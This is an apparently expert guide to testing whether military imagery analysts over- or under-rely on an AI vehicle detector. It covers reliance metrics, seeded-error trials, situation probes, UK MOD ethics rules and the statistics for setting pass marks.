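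An analyst disregards a mark by leaving it out of the report. They correct it by deleting it from the system, so that the next shift doesn't report it. They challenge it by taking it to somebody who can act on it, such as a supervisor who can order another image. If the software has no way to delete a mark, the analyst can't correct one, however well they understand the system. The team should check that each action is possible before it tests whether analysts take it.

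The argument applies better to false marks than to missed vehicles. When the detector misses a vehicle, there is no mark to reject, and the analyst accepts the error by not opening the tile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the standard names for these mistakes: an error of commission is acting on wrong guidance from the system, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert. A test of the analyst needs to include both false marks and missed vehicles.

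Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the system is more reliable. Blanchard and Bruun worry most about automation bias combined with speed. They argue that, at worst, the operator passively approves whatever a decision support system recommends, and the system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon.

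### A reliance test, step by step

A reliance test checks whether operators accept a system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Asking operators how much they rely on the system is not a good substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

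Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adapted a procedure from research on how people use human advisers. For the vehicle detector, it would go like this:

1. The team collects tiles whose true contents it knows from another source, such as a ground survey.
2. The analyst looks at a tile without the detector's output and decides whether it contains the vehicle.
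3. The software shows whether the detector marked the tile.
4. The analyst decides again, and can keep or change the first answer.
5. The team compares both answers, and the detector's output, with the truth.

The second step is easy to leave out, but the results are hard to interpret without it. When an analyst agrees with a mark, whether correct or wrong, it is unclear whether the mark influenced them or they would have reached the same answer unaided.

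The team deliberately includes some errors among the outputs, called seeded errors. The best source is the detector's own record of mistakes, because it might never make the errors that the team invents. A mark in the middle of an empty lake would show very little because it is easy to reject. The team also needs tiles in which the detector missed a vehicle.

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. An analyst who knows that the detector often marks harvesters by mistake has a reason to look twice at a mark in a field in August. That kind of knowledge doesn't help when the detector marks one ordinary hedge in a thousand for no apparent reason, and the analyst can catch the error only by examining the image. A test of understanding should therefore consist mostly of errors caused by known weaknesses.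 A few random errors are still useful because they show how carefully the analyst looks at the image.

A team that seeds errors into a live shift must make sure that the errors never reach a commander. The supervisor could keep a list of the false marks and remove them before the report goes out. If the unit can't guarantee this, the team should replay a recorded shift instead.

### Two rates and one misleading average

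Schemmer and colleagues score only the cases in which the person and the system disagree at first, because otherwise nobody can tell which of the two the person relied on. They calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = times the operator switched to the system's right answer ÷ times the operator started wrong and the system was right

relative self-reliance = times the operator kept their own right answer ÷ times the operator started right and the system was wrong

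Suppose an analyst judges 100 tiles. The analyst's first answer and the detector's answer are both right on 60 tiles and both wrong on 10. On another 20, the analyst is wrong at first and the detector is right. The analyst switches to the detector's answer on 16 of these, so relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 0.80. On the last 10, the analyst is right at first and the detector is wrong. The analyst keeps the first answer on only 4 of these, so relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40.

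The analyst was right on 70 tiles alone and on 80 with the detector's help. A project report could present this as a ten-point improvement and leave it there, without mentioning that the detector talked the analyst out of six correct answers. Compare three other analysts who start with the same answers:

| Analyst | Switched to a right output, out of 20 | Held firm against a wrong output, out of 10 | Right at the end, out of 100 |
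|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst above | 16 (0.80) | 4 (0.40) | 80 |
| Checks the image again | 12 (0.60) | 8 (0.80) | 80 |
| Always follows the detector | 20 (1.00) | 0 (0.00) | 80 |
| Never changes an answer | 0 (0.00) | 10 (1.00) | 70 |

Three of the four analysts, including one who contributes nothing, have the same overall accuracy as the detector on these tiles, and none of the four improves on it. To improve on it, an analyst has to reject more wrong outputs than right ones. The analyst who checks the image again rejects 8 wrong outputs and 8 right ones, so the gains and losses cancel out.

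The team can also compare how often each analyst switched when the detector was right and when it was wrong. The first analyst switched 80% of the time when the detector was right and 60% when it was wrong, a gap of 20 points. The analyst who checks again switched 60% and 20% of the time, a gap of 40 points. The two who always do the same thing have no gap. The comparison is rough, because tiles that an analyst gets wrong alone are probably harder for them than the others, but it distinguishes analysts who judge each case from those who act out of habit.

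Schemmer and colleagues' results show why this is useful. They asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model, and chose the 16 reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them. People who saw the advice without explanations kept their right answers against wrong advice about 72% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But when the same people started with a wrong answer and the advice was correct, they rejected it about 70% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

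*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows a similar problem. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by between 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The overall rate rose because people became slightly more willing to follow advice, most of which was evidently worth following.

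The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than feature-only explanations did, but less likely to keep a right answer than no explanation did.

Researchers have not settled on these two rates as the standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the alternatives, reports that there is limited research on whether the measures are valid across fields. Researchers also disagree about cases where the person and the system are both wrong at first but the person ends up right. One approach counts this as appropriate reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out.

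Neither rate includes the ten cases in the example where the operator and the system were both wrong. A military team should count these separately, because each could put a false vehicle in a report or leave a real one out.

The team can choose how often the detector is wrong, but not how often the analyst is wrong before seeing its output. A very good analyst might make only five such mistakes, which is too few to show whether they accept corrections. The team should first try the tiles, without the detector's marks, on a few other analysts to find out which are hard, then include enough hard tiles in the test.

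### What the two-step procedure changes

On a normal shift, the analyst uses the marks to choose which tiles to open. The test requires the analyst to judge each tile before seeing the mark, so it changes the job it is supposed to measure.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already studied a case is mentally prepared for the advice, and may be less likely to follow it when it is wrong. They may also stick to their first answer when the advice is right, which could partly explain why people refused so many corrections in the hotel review experiment. Both effects make operators look more independent than they are. An analyst who rejects 40% of the wrong marks in the test may well do worse on shift.

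The team can check by giving the same tiles to two randomly chosen groups of analysts. One group sees the tiles unmarked, and the other sees them with the detector's output from the start, as on a shift. Suppose the detector falsely marks a vehicle on 20 tiles that contain none. If the first group reports a vehicle in 10% of those tiles and the second group in 45%, the false marks caused an extra 35 percentage points of error.

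This shows whether the test results are likely to hold on a real shift. It doesn't show which analyst changed their mind, so it can't replace the two-step test when the team has to decide whether one person is ready. Schemmer and colleagues suggest a related method, in which researchers use answers that people gave without advice to estimate what an operator would have decided alone.

### Pausing the simulation

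A reliance test records what the analyst decided but not what they thought was happening. An analyst might reject a false mark because they know about harvesters, or because they are rejecting everything after a bad night. Situation probes help reveal the analyst's thinking. The team runs a realistic simulation, stops it without warning, blanks the screens and asks the analyst a few short questions.

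The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. Endsley divides situation awareness into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Suppose ice has formed on the lens of the camera that covers the northern half of the area, and the detector has stopped marking anything there. The team pauses the simulation half an hour later and asks:

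- "Where has the detector marked nothing for the last half hour?" (In the north.)
- "What is the most likely reason?" (A fault, because even empty farmland normally produces some false marks.)
- "If nobody does anything, what will be wrong with the next report?" (It will describe the north as clear when nobody has searched it.)

The team scores the answers against the simulation's record. An analyst who can't answer the first question hasn't noticed the problem. An analyst who answers it but blames a quiet night has noticed the problem but misunderstood it, and needs different training.

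The main argument for probes is that they can reveal a mistaken picture of events before it leads to a bad decision, or when luck has prevented one. Questions at the end of the shift are less reliable because the analyst may by then know how things turned out and wrongly remember having suspected the fault all along. Human-factors researchers have used probes for decades, particularly in aviation, which is a reason to take them seriously. But searching still images at a desk is a rather different job from flying an aircraft, so the aviation evidence may not fully apply.

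There are several objections:

- Blank screens test memory. An analyst who can find the camera's status in two seconds has no need to remember it, and may do badly in the test but well on shift.
- The questions give hints. Once a probe has asked about the northern half, the analyst will probably keep an eye on it.
- The pause interrupts the work. It may break the analyst's concentration, or give a tired person a welcome rest.
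- An analyst can understand the situation perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

The team can deal with some of these problems by asking only about things the analyst needs to keep in mind, changing the questions between pauses, and putting the most important seeded error before the first pause. It can also run the same scenario without pauses for some analysts and compare their decisions with those of the analysts who were paused. Alternatively, it can leave the screens on and time the answers, on the theory that someone following events will answer faster. This avoids the memory problem, but the analyst can then look up things they had not noticed.

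The last objection has no such fix, so probes can supplement a reliance test but not replace it.

### Making the test resemble a shift

An analyst who rejects false marks in a quiet classroom may not do so at work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that users need to understand how AI outputs may affect their biases, especially in stressful situations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research in which time limits made automation bias more likely. The test therefore has to recreate the conditions that matter in service, such as stress and time pressure.

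| Condition | How the team could create it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 293 marks to deal with in 40 minutes, with phone calls to answer | Whether the analyst stops opening tiles and reports marks unseen |
| Fatigue | The same kind of test at the start of a day shift and the end of a night shift | The change in each of the two rates |
| Rare errors | Several hours of correct outputs before the first seeded error | Whether the analyst notices it, and how long this takes |
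| Degraded sensors | Haze or blur that gets gradually worse | When the analyst stops relying on the marks |
| Rank pressure | A senior officer, played by a member of the team, who phones to say that the detector has found a brigade and asks for confirmation | Whether the analyst still reports the uncertainty |
| Reversion to manual work | The detector stops without notice | Which tiles the analyst searches first, and what they report as unsearched |

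Rare errors are the hardest to reproduce. In the quiet area, only about one unmarked tile in 1,900 contains a vehicle. An analyst would have to open about 19,000 unmarked tiles to find ten such tiles, which would take around 26 hours at five seconds each. The team therefore has to seed errors, but an analyst who finds ten missed vehicles in an hour will soon start checking everything.

Reliability seems to encourage over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were constantly very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. A test full of errors would therefore make analysts look more careful than they are. The team could instead give each analyst a long, realistic session with only one or two seeded errors, and combine the results. Twenty analysts with two errors each would provide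 40 observations. The team would learn a good deal about the group from these but almost nothing about any one analyst, so it would still need a test with more errors to assess individuals.

The briefing also affects the result. If the team announces that the session contains seeded errors, analysts will look for them. It is better to give analysts the same information about the detector's error rates that they would have in service, and to tell them about the seeded errors afterwards.

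Workload needs care because the same number of marks may overwhelm a new analyst and bore an experienced one. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024) used EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, to measure workload. Most development teams will have to use simpler signs, such as how many tiles the analyst leaves unopened.

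The team should introduce these conditions one or two at a time. If an analyst wrongly reports a harvester while tired, overloaded with marks and on the phone to a colonel, the team will not know which of the three conditions caused the error.

### Evidence from soldiers, cadets and the public

The largest of these experiments tested civilians. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 in the United Kingdom, to identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

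The survey suggests that a two-hour briefing could teach an analyst who was wary of the detector just enough to trust it too much. It compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned, so it doesn't prove that a course would have this effect. The result is still a good reason to run a reliance test after a short course instead of assuming that some training is better than none.

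In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Respondents identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer, much as in the two-step test. According to Defense One (2026), the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to make an automation bias error.

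Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that training explains the cadets' results. People who choose an army career may differ from others their age in many ways. The public survey was also complete by June 2023, so the cadets had about two more years to get used to chatbots and their mistakes. The cadets answered a survey that typically took 12 minutes, for a few bonus marks, in conditions very different from those of a night shift.

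In Australia, officer cadets seem to have ignored the AI altogether. In August and September 2024, for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 12 video clips to each of 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera, and the cadet had about 20 seconds to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

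The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong, even though the cadets made many mistakes that a correct label could have prevented. In one set of clips, they made the correct decision much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that they had told the cadets the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The second is that people tend to trust what they can see for themselves. The second explanation may not apply to the vehicle detector, because a vehicle in an aerial image may be a small grey smudge, which gives the analyst much less reason to trust their own eyes. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Because the cadets made no decision before they saw the labels, nobody can calculate the two rates from this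 experiment.

Evidence from serving personnel also shows people relying on AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real targeting system. The participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

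Some of this caution may have been sensible. A person who declines to attack because many civilians would die may accept the system's identification of the target but judge the attack disproportionate. A reliance test for targeting should therefore have operators judge separately whether the identification is right and whether the attack should go ahead.

British personnel took part in a related trial in October 2025, when Dstl and the US defence research agency DARPA tested AI for battlefield triage with military medics at sites including Colchester and RAF Brize Norton, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*. They studied whether medics would be more willing to rely on AI that matched human decision-making. Willingness is worth measuring, but a medic who relied on every triage category from the AI, including the wrong ones,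 would get a very high score for willingness.

Relying too little on a system can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by believing a wrong classification. Testing only for automation bias would miss crews that reject correct classifications.

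### Why did the analyst accept the mark?

If an analyst reports 12 out of 20 false marks as vehicles, the report alone doesn't show why. The analyst may not understand the detector, or may have had no time to look or no authority to leave a mark out. They may also have doubted the marks but had nothing to check them against.

Blanchard and Bruun describe how an organisation can cause the problem through its "control architecture", which includes how much of the process is automatic and the rules about who may authorise what. According to reports, a person must still approve each strike when Israel's Gospel system is used, but the process moves quickly from recommendation to attack. Blanchard and Bruun warn that such an arrangement could become automatic targeting even though a person formally remains in control. This could happen without that person misunderstanding anything.

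A simple way to separate these causes is to ask the analyst for a private judgement just after they send the report. The team asks, "How likely is it that this mark is really the vehicle?" and promises not to pass the answer on. If the analyst says 90% about a harvester, they have misjudged the mark. If they say 20% but reported it as a vehicle, they recognised that the mark was probably wrong, and something else made them report it.

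The more thorough way is to remove the possible causes one after another and see when the mistakes stop. In this invented example, four analysts each make the same number of mistakes on a normal shift. The team then gives them time, authority and another source in turn, and tests them each time on a new set of 20 false marks of similar difficulty.

| Conditions | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C | Analyst D |
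|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shift | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| No time limit | 11 | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| No time limit, and freedom to leave out marks without the supervisor's approval | 11 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| All of this, and a radar picture of the same fields | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Analyst B needed time, Analyst C needed authority, and Analyst D needed another source of information, which no course on the detector would have provided. Only Analyst A still reports half of the false marks when given all three, and so is the most likely to have misunderstood the detector.

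Even then, Analyst A may instead be poor at recognising vehicles in aerial images, with or without a detector. The two-step test can settle this, because it records what the analyst decides before seeing the mark. If Analyst A calls the harvesters vehicles at that stage, the problem is image reading. If they correctly call them harvesters but change their answer when the mark appears, they are giving the mark too much weight.

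Real results will be less tidy, partly because the causes overlap. An analyst can't use a radar picture without time to look at it, so the conditions in the table build on one another. People also improve with practice, so some analysts should work through the conditions in a different order.

Kahn and colleagues generally attribute over-reliance to human error and not to the technology, but they make an exception for procedures that require operators to follow a system's recommendations without thinking critically about them. If a unit's standing instructions require every mark with a score above 0.9 to go into the report, an analyst who reports a false mark with such a score has followed the rule. The team should read those instructions before the test, and repeat part of the test with the rule suspended.

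## Running the trial and setting the pass mark

A team can learn a lot by trying a reliance test on three friendly analysts, but it can't decide from their results whether the detector is ready for service. That decision requires a trial with enough people and seeded errors to make a lucky result unlikely.

For now, a team has to write its own protocol because there is little to copy, though it can borrow from the rules in JSP 936 for testing the AI itself. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on the technology and neglected how it fits in with its operators, which may affect its performance. In *Proposed Standard* (2025), HFES, an American professional body for human factors, proposed writing a standard for testing AI with actual users. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and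 evaluation of military AI*, think that traditional human-factors methods need adapting.

### The protocol in order

The team starts with a dated document that fixes the acceptance criteria. It gives the pass marks, the numbers of operators and seeded errors, the version of the detector, its threshold, and the course that the analysts will have taken. It also defines what counts as catching an error, including whether an analyst who reports a false mark but calls it "doubtful" has caught it. That decision could easily change a score by two or three, and a team that already knows the scores will be tempted to be generous. The document should also cover mishaps, such as what to do with the results of an analyst whose software crashes. Somebody outside the team should keep a copy.

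Next, the team chooses the operators. The developers' colleagues and the two analysts who have been trying out early versions for a year are convenient but poor choices, because they know how the detector behaves far better than a corporal who joined the unit last month. Operational testing in the United States measures how well a system does its job when "representative personnel" use it in its planned environment, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). If the project has a Target Audience Description, which defines the people who will operate the equipment, the team should recruit from that group. It should pick names at random from the duty roster, including night shifts and new arrivals, because a supervisor who chooses the participants may well send the best analysts, or the ones the unit can most easily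 spare.

In paragraph 160 of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence recommends that data for checking a model cover the breadth of its operating conditions, with edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary. Test cases for people need the same spread, because the right response changes with the conditions.

| Position | Example | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the operating conditions | Clear farmland in June, with a false mark on a harvester | Reject that mark and carry on using the others |
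| At the edge | Thin haze, or a dusting of snow on a few fields | Open more tiles, and report the extra uncertainty |
| Outside | A snow-covered town, or images from a different camera | Set the marks aside and tell the supervisor |

Borderline cases are the hardest to score. If three experienced analysts can't agree on what to do with a hazy batch, the team shouldn't fail a new analyst over it. The team should decide on the correct answer before the trial or leave the batch out.

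The test tiles must also not have been used to train either the detector or the analysts. The detector will probably make fewer mistakes on tiles it was trained on than it would in service, and analysts who saw a tile during the course may simply remember the answer. Splitting the tiles at random doesn't prevent this, because two neighbouring tiles from the same morning may show the same harvester. It is safer to take the test tiles from different places and dates from the training tiles. JSP 936 describes a separate team that uses its own data to verify the model. It makes sense to separate the roles here too, so the person who teaches the course shouldn't choose the test.

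Before the trial, the team rehearses with two or three people whose scores won't count, to find confusing instructions and impossible time limits. A small rehearsal early in development is even better. The US Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls early testing of matters such as calibrated trust critical to avoiding costly rework. The team makes no changes to the trial after the last rehearsal.

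Every analyst gets the same briefing and sees the cases in a different random order. The person supervising should not know which marks are false, since a glance can give one away. Two people then score the answers separately against the key, without seeing the analysts' names.

The team then reports the failures by type: which errors the analysts accepted, which correct marks they rejected, and under what conditions. It should also list everyone who started but didn't finish. Reporting only that 22 out of 24 analysts passed would do little to help whoever has to fix the display or the course.

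### When a trial needs ethics approval

Under paragraph 83 of JSP 936, research with human participants must comply with a separate publication, JSP 536. Its directive is the Ministry of Defence's *Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2024). Research within its scope needs a favourable review from a Scientific Assessment Committee and then from the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC). A project is in scope only if it meets all three of these conditions:

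- The ministry carries out, funds or sponsors the project, or its staff take part as researchers or participants in work relevant to their role.
- The project is research, which means an attempt to gain new knowledge that people can apply beyond the setting of the study.
- The project involves human participants.

A trial with serving analysts meets the first condition, so the answer usually depends on the second. The Ministry of Defence does not count the evaluation of training as research. Its guidance on the directive, *Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2022), also treats equipment evaluation as a separate activity that needs no review. In an equipment evaluation, a team measures performance against defined system requirements and may record things like procedural errors and how hard people felt they were working. An acceptance trial of the vehicle detector would look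 much like this.

| What the team does | Probable category | Is review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether analysts who took the course have reached its standard | Evaluation of training | Probably not |
| Tests the detector with analysts against its written requirements, in normal working conditions | Equipment evaluation | Probably not |
| Compares two displays to find out how explanations affect reliance, and publishes the result | Research | Yes |
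| Keeps analysts awake for thirty hours and then tests them | Depends on the purpose | Ask, because the stress exceeds that of their normal work |

Reliance tests are harder to classify. Under paragraph 13 of the directive, people who test equipment count as human participants if a key output of the study is the equipment's effect on them and the team collects human data, such as data on behaviour. How far a false mark changes an analyst's answer is arguably such an effect. Even so, the trial would need review only if it were research, and checking one detector against its own requirements probably isn't. But the trial probably would be research if the team also planned a technical report to tell other projects how analysts respond to false marks, because the Ministry of Defence counts technical reports and briefing notes as publication when their purpose is to add to knowledge or inform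 policy.

The research sponsor, which is legally responsible for the study, and the chief investigator, who leads it, make the decision together. If they are unsure, they can ask MODREC for a non-binding opinion. I expect most teams running a reliance test to need one.

MODREC (2026) tells applicants to expect an ethics review of around two months, plus time for the scientific review and revisions. Some projects qualify for a shorter "proportionate" review, with a decision within 20 working days of a valid application, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Applying for approval for MOD research involving humans* (2014, updated July 2026). Nobody may approach participants until the sponsor gives permission. The team should therefore apply while it is still collecting tiles.

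Some of MODREC's questions are worth answering even when no review is needed. Applicants must justify the number of participants, show that the sample represents the target population, and explain how they will deal with pressure on subordinates to take part. They must also tell participants whether taking part, or refusing, could affect their careers. An analyst who thinks a bad score will reach the commanding officer may refuse, or may reject every doubtful mark to look careful. Storing the trial results under codes and testing individuals for their jobs on a separate occasion helps.

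Consent also affects who is tested. A school can order analysts to sit a test, but research is voluntary, and the volunteers may be keener than their colleagues. The team can at least compare the volunteers' experience with that of the whole roster. To run a test without notice, such as a detector failure in the middle of a shift, the team could ask analysts to agree in advance to one at some point in the next two months.

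### Has this analyst passed?

Suppose an analyst catches 60% of the detector's false marks in the long run. In a test with ten false marks, they will catch six on average but may catch eight by luck. If the pass mark is eight, how often will they pass?

If an analyst catches each error with probability *p*, the chance of catching exactly *k* out of *n* errors is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

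Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* errors the analyst catches. For eight out of ten, there are 45 ways, each with a probability of 0.6⁸ × 0.4², so the chance is 12.1%. The chance of catching nine is 4.0%, and the chance of catching all ten is 0.6%. These add up to about 17%, so roughly one in six analysts of this standard would pass. By the same calculation, an analyst who catches 90% of false marks has a 93% chance of passing, so 7% of these good analysts would fail.

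| Seeded errors | Pass mark | Analyst who catches 60% passes | Analyst who catches 90% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 7% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 26% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 17 | 2% | 13% |
| 40 | 32 | under 1% | under 2% |

Raising the pass mark reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Only a longer test reduces both.

Which mistake is worse depends on the job. Suppose 100 analysts finish the course, of whom 80 catch 90% of false marks and 20 catch 60%. If the test contains ten false marks and the pass mark is 8, about six of the good analysts fail and three of the weak ones pass. With a pass mark of 9, about 21 good analysts fail and one weak one passes. Raising the mark from 8 to 9 therefore fails between six and seven more good analysts for each additional weak one it keeps out. That is worthwhile if failing means another day of practice and a weak analyst might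 send a patrol to the wrong place every night for a year. It is not worthwhile if the unit is so short of analysts that nobody would be left to search the images.

Retakes lower the standard even when the pass mark stays the same. An analyst who catches 60% of false marks and doesn't improve between attempts has a 42% chance of passing at least one of three tests with ten errors each. A retake should follow more training, use new cases and probably contain more errors.

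Requiring analysts to pass several tests has the opposite effect. If each of the analyst's four requirements has a test that a good analyst fails 7% of the time, and the results are independent, about a quarter of good analysts will fail at least one. The team should work out the chance of passing the whole set before it sets any of the pass marks.

The formula assumes that every error is equally hard to catch and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. Neither assumption is quite true, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how large the test should be. The test also needs a limit on rejecting correct marks, and the same calculation works for that limit.

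### Will analysts in general pass?

Whoever decides whether to put the detector into service needs to know how analysts who haven't taken the test would do, including some who haven't joined the unit yet. If 22 of the 24 analysts in the trial pass, the pass rate is 92%, but another 24 from the same roster might do worse.

A lower confidence bound shows how far the true pass rate could plausibly fall below the observed one. The team looks for the pass rate at which at least 22 of 24 analysts would pass only 5% of the time. The same formula, with analysts in place of errors, gives a rate of about 76%. The team can say with 95% confidence that at least 76% of such analysts would pass, but it can't claim 90%.

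If the true pass rate were 90%, the chance that all *n* analysts pass would be 0.9^*n*. This is 5.2% for 28 analysts and 4.7% for 29, so the team needs 29 analysts, all of whom pass, to show a pass rate of at least 90% at this confidence. To allow one failure it needs 46 analysts, and to allow two it needs 61.

The confidence that JSP 936 requires in the AI's own performance depends on the risk of failure, and it seems reasonable to treat operators the same way. JSP 936 doesn't prescribe 95%, and for software that sorts personnel queries, 80% confidence might be enough. At that level, if 16 analysts took the test and all passed, that would be enough to show a pass rate of at least 90%.

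When analysts differ widely in skill, a trial that gives 24 of them ten cases each should be treated as a sample of 24 people, not 240 independent observations. Suppose the analysts catch 216 of the 240 errors, or 90%. Nearly everyone may have caught nine, but the total would be the same if 20 analysts caught all ten and four caught only four each. In the second case, the result depends mainly on how many weaker analysts happened to take part, and the team has only 24 people from which to estimate how common such analysts are. Testing the same four people on another ten errors would add almost nothing to that estimate.

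Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by a "design effect":

effective number = *N* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*N* is the number of analysts, *m* is the number of cases each one sees, and *ρ* measures how alike one analyst's results are, compared with results from different analysts. The 240 observations are all independent if *ρ* is 0, but they count as only 24 if *ρ* is 1, because each analyst then gets everything right or everything wrong. In the example with four weak analysts, *ρ* is about 0.53, so the 240 observations count as about 41 independent ones. This lowers the lower bound on the share of errors caught from roughly 87% to 82%.

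For this purpose, adding analysts is better than adding cases. Twenty analysts with two errors each give 40 observations, equivalent to about 26 independent ones at the same *ρ*.

If all 24 analysts see the same ten tiles, the team has tested only ten of the detector's mistakes, and one unusually obvious barn will raise everybody's score. Giving analysts different sets of tiles tests more mistakes and means that one easy tile affects fewer scores, provided the sets are about equally hard.

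### Where the pass mark comes from

A pass mark of eight out of ten is easy to misread, and it seems sensible mainly because schools have long used similar marks. An analyst who catches exactly eight of ten errors has shown, with 95% confidence, only that they catch at least 49% of such errors. To show with the same confidence that they catch at least 90%, an analyst would have to catch 29 errors without missing any. Even an analyst who catches 95% of errors would do that less than a quarter of the time.

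A more practical approach is to choose two levels of ability, one at which analysts should nearly always pass and one at which they should nearly always fail, and then look for a test that separates them. The 90% and 60% levels above are an example, and a team has to be able to justify the levels it chooses.

The best way to justify the pass mark is by the consequences of error. On a day with 198 false marks, analysts who catch 90% of them send about 20 false vehicles to the commander, while analysts who catch 60% send about 79. If patrols can check 20 false reports a day but 79 would overwhelm them, the unit has a practical reason for setting the two levels at 90% and 60%. The team should ask the people who run the patrols how many false reports they can check. Missed vehicles need a separate calculation.

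The pass mark can also start from performance without the AI. JSP 936 allows that an AI system might only have to be "Globally At Least Equivalent" to what it replaces (paragraph 77), and accepts a similar argument where AI replaces human decisions (paragraph 208). If the unit's analysts found 85% of vehicles by eye, they should find at least that many with the detector. For the comparison to be fair, a second group of analysts should search the same tiles without the detector during the trial, because an old figure may come from easier images.

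Equivalence can still be too low a standard. If the detector lets the unit search ten times the area, the same miss rate could leave ten times as many vehicles unreported, and commanders may send convoys into places they used to avoid.

When neither figure exists, the team must rely on expert judgement. Professional examiners often use the Angoff method, in which judges picture a candidate who is only just good enough and estimate the chance that this person would get each item right. Five experienced analysts might put the chance at 0.9 for a false mark on an obvious barn and 0.5 for a harvester half hidden by a tree. If their average estimates for the ten tiles add up to 7.6, the pass mark is 8.

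Unlike the other two approaches, this adjusts the mark for the difficulty of the tiles. But the judges can only describe what they think a competent analyst does. They may overlook the same things as everyone they trained, and their estimates don't show whether ordinary competence is safe enough. A team would do best to derive the required level from the consequences, treat performance without the AI as a minimum, and use the judges to check that the tiles are neither too easy nor too hard.

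### Units with only a handful of operators

Some systems have only five operators in the country. Even if all five pass, the lower bound on the pass rate is only 55%. No statistical method can make results from five people evidence about operators in general.

Often the team doesn't need such evidence. If these five are the only people who will use the system, the team can test all of them. It should put its effort into long individual tests, because a test with 40 errors separates good operators from weak ones far better than a test with ten. Forty errors in an afternoon would make anybody suspicious, so the team should spread them over several weeks of shifts. The report should give each person's result under a code, and any summary should say "five out of five passed" rather than "a 100% pass rate", which invites people to generalise.

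The problem returns when someone leaves. Each newcomer has to pass the same individual test before working alone, and the team can combine the results over the years, as long as the detector and the course stay much the same. The team could also borrow people from a unit with similar work, after giving them the same training. It should report the borrowed people's results separately, because photographic analysts from another service may be better or worse at reading these images.

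### How a trial misleads

A trial can follow the protocol and still produce the wrong result. These four faults usually leave some evidence, but the team has to look for it.

| Fault | What it looks like in the results |
|---|---|
| Too many seeded errors, so analysts become suspicious | Analysts reject more false marks as the session goes on, but also more correct ones |
| Practice on the test items | High scores and very quick answers on old tiles, with lower scores on new tiles of the same kind |
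| An average that hides a dangerous misconception | Good scores on most types of error and a very poor score on one |
| A pass mark set after the results | A mark just below a cluster of scores, with no dated document to explain it |

Analysts who become more suspicious during a trial can appear to have become more skilled. Suppose they reject 60% of false marks and 10% of correct ones in the first hour, and 85% and 35% in the third. A report that gave only the figures for false marks would show a great improvement. But the gap between the two rates is 50 points in both hours, so the analysts may be rejecting more of everything without being any better at telling correct marks from false ones. The results from the first hour are the better guide to a normal shift.

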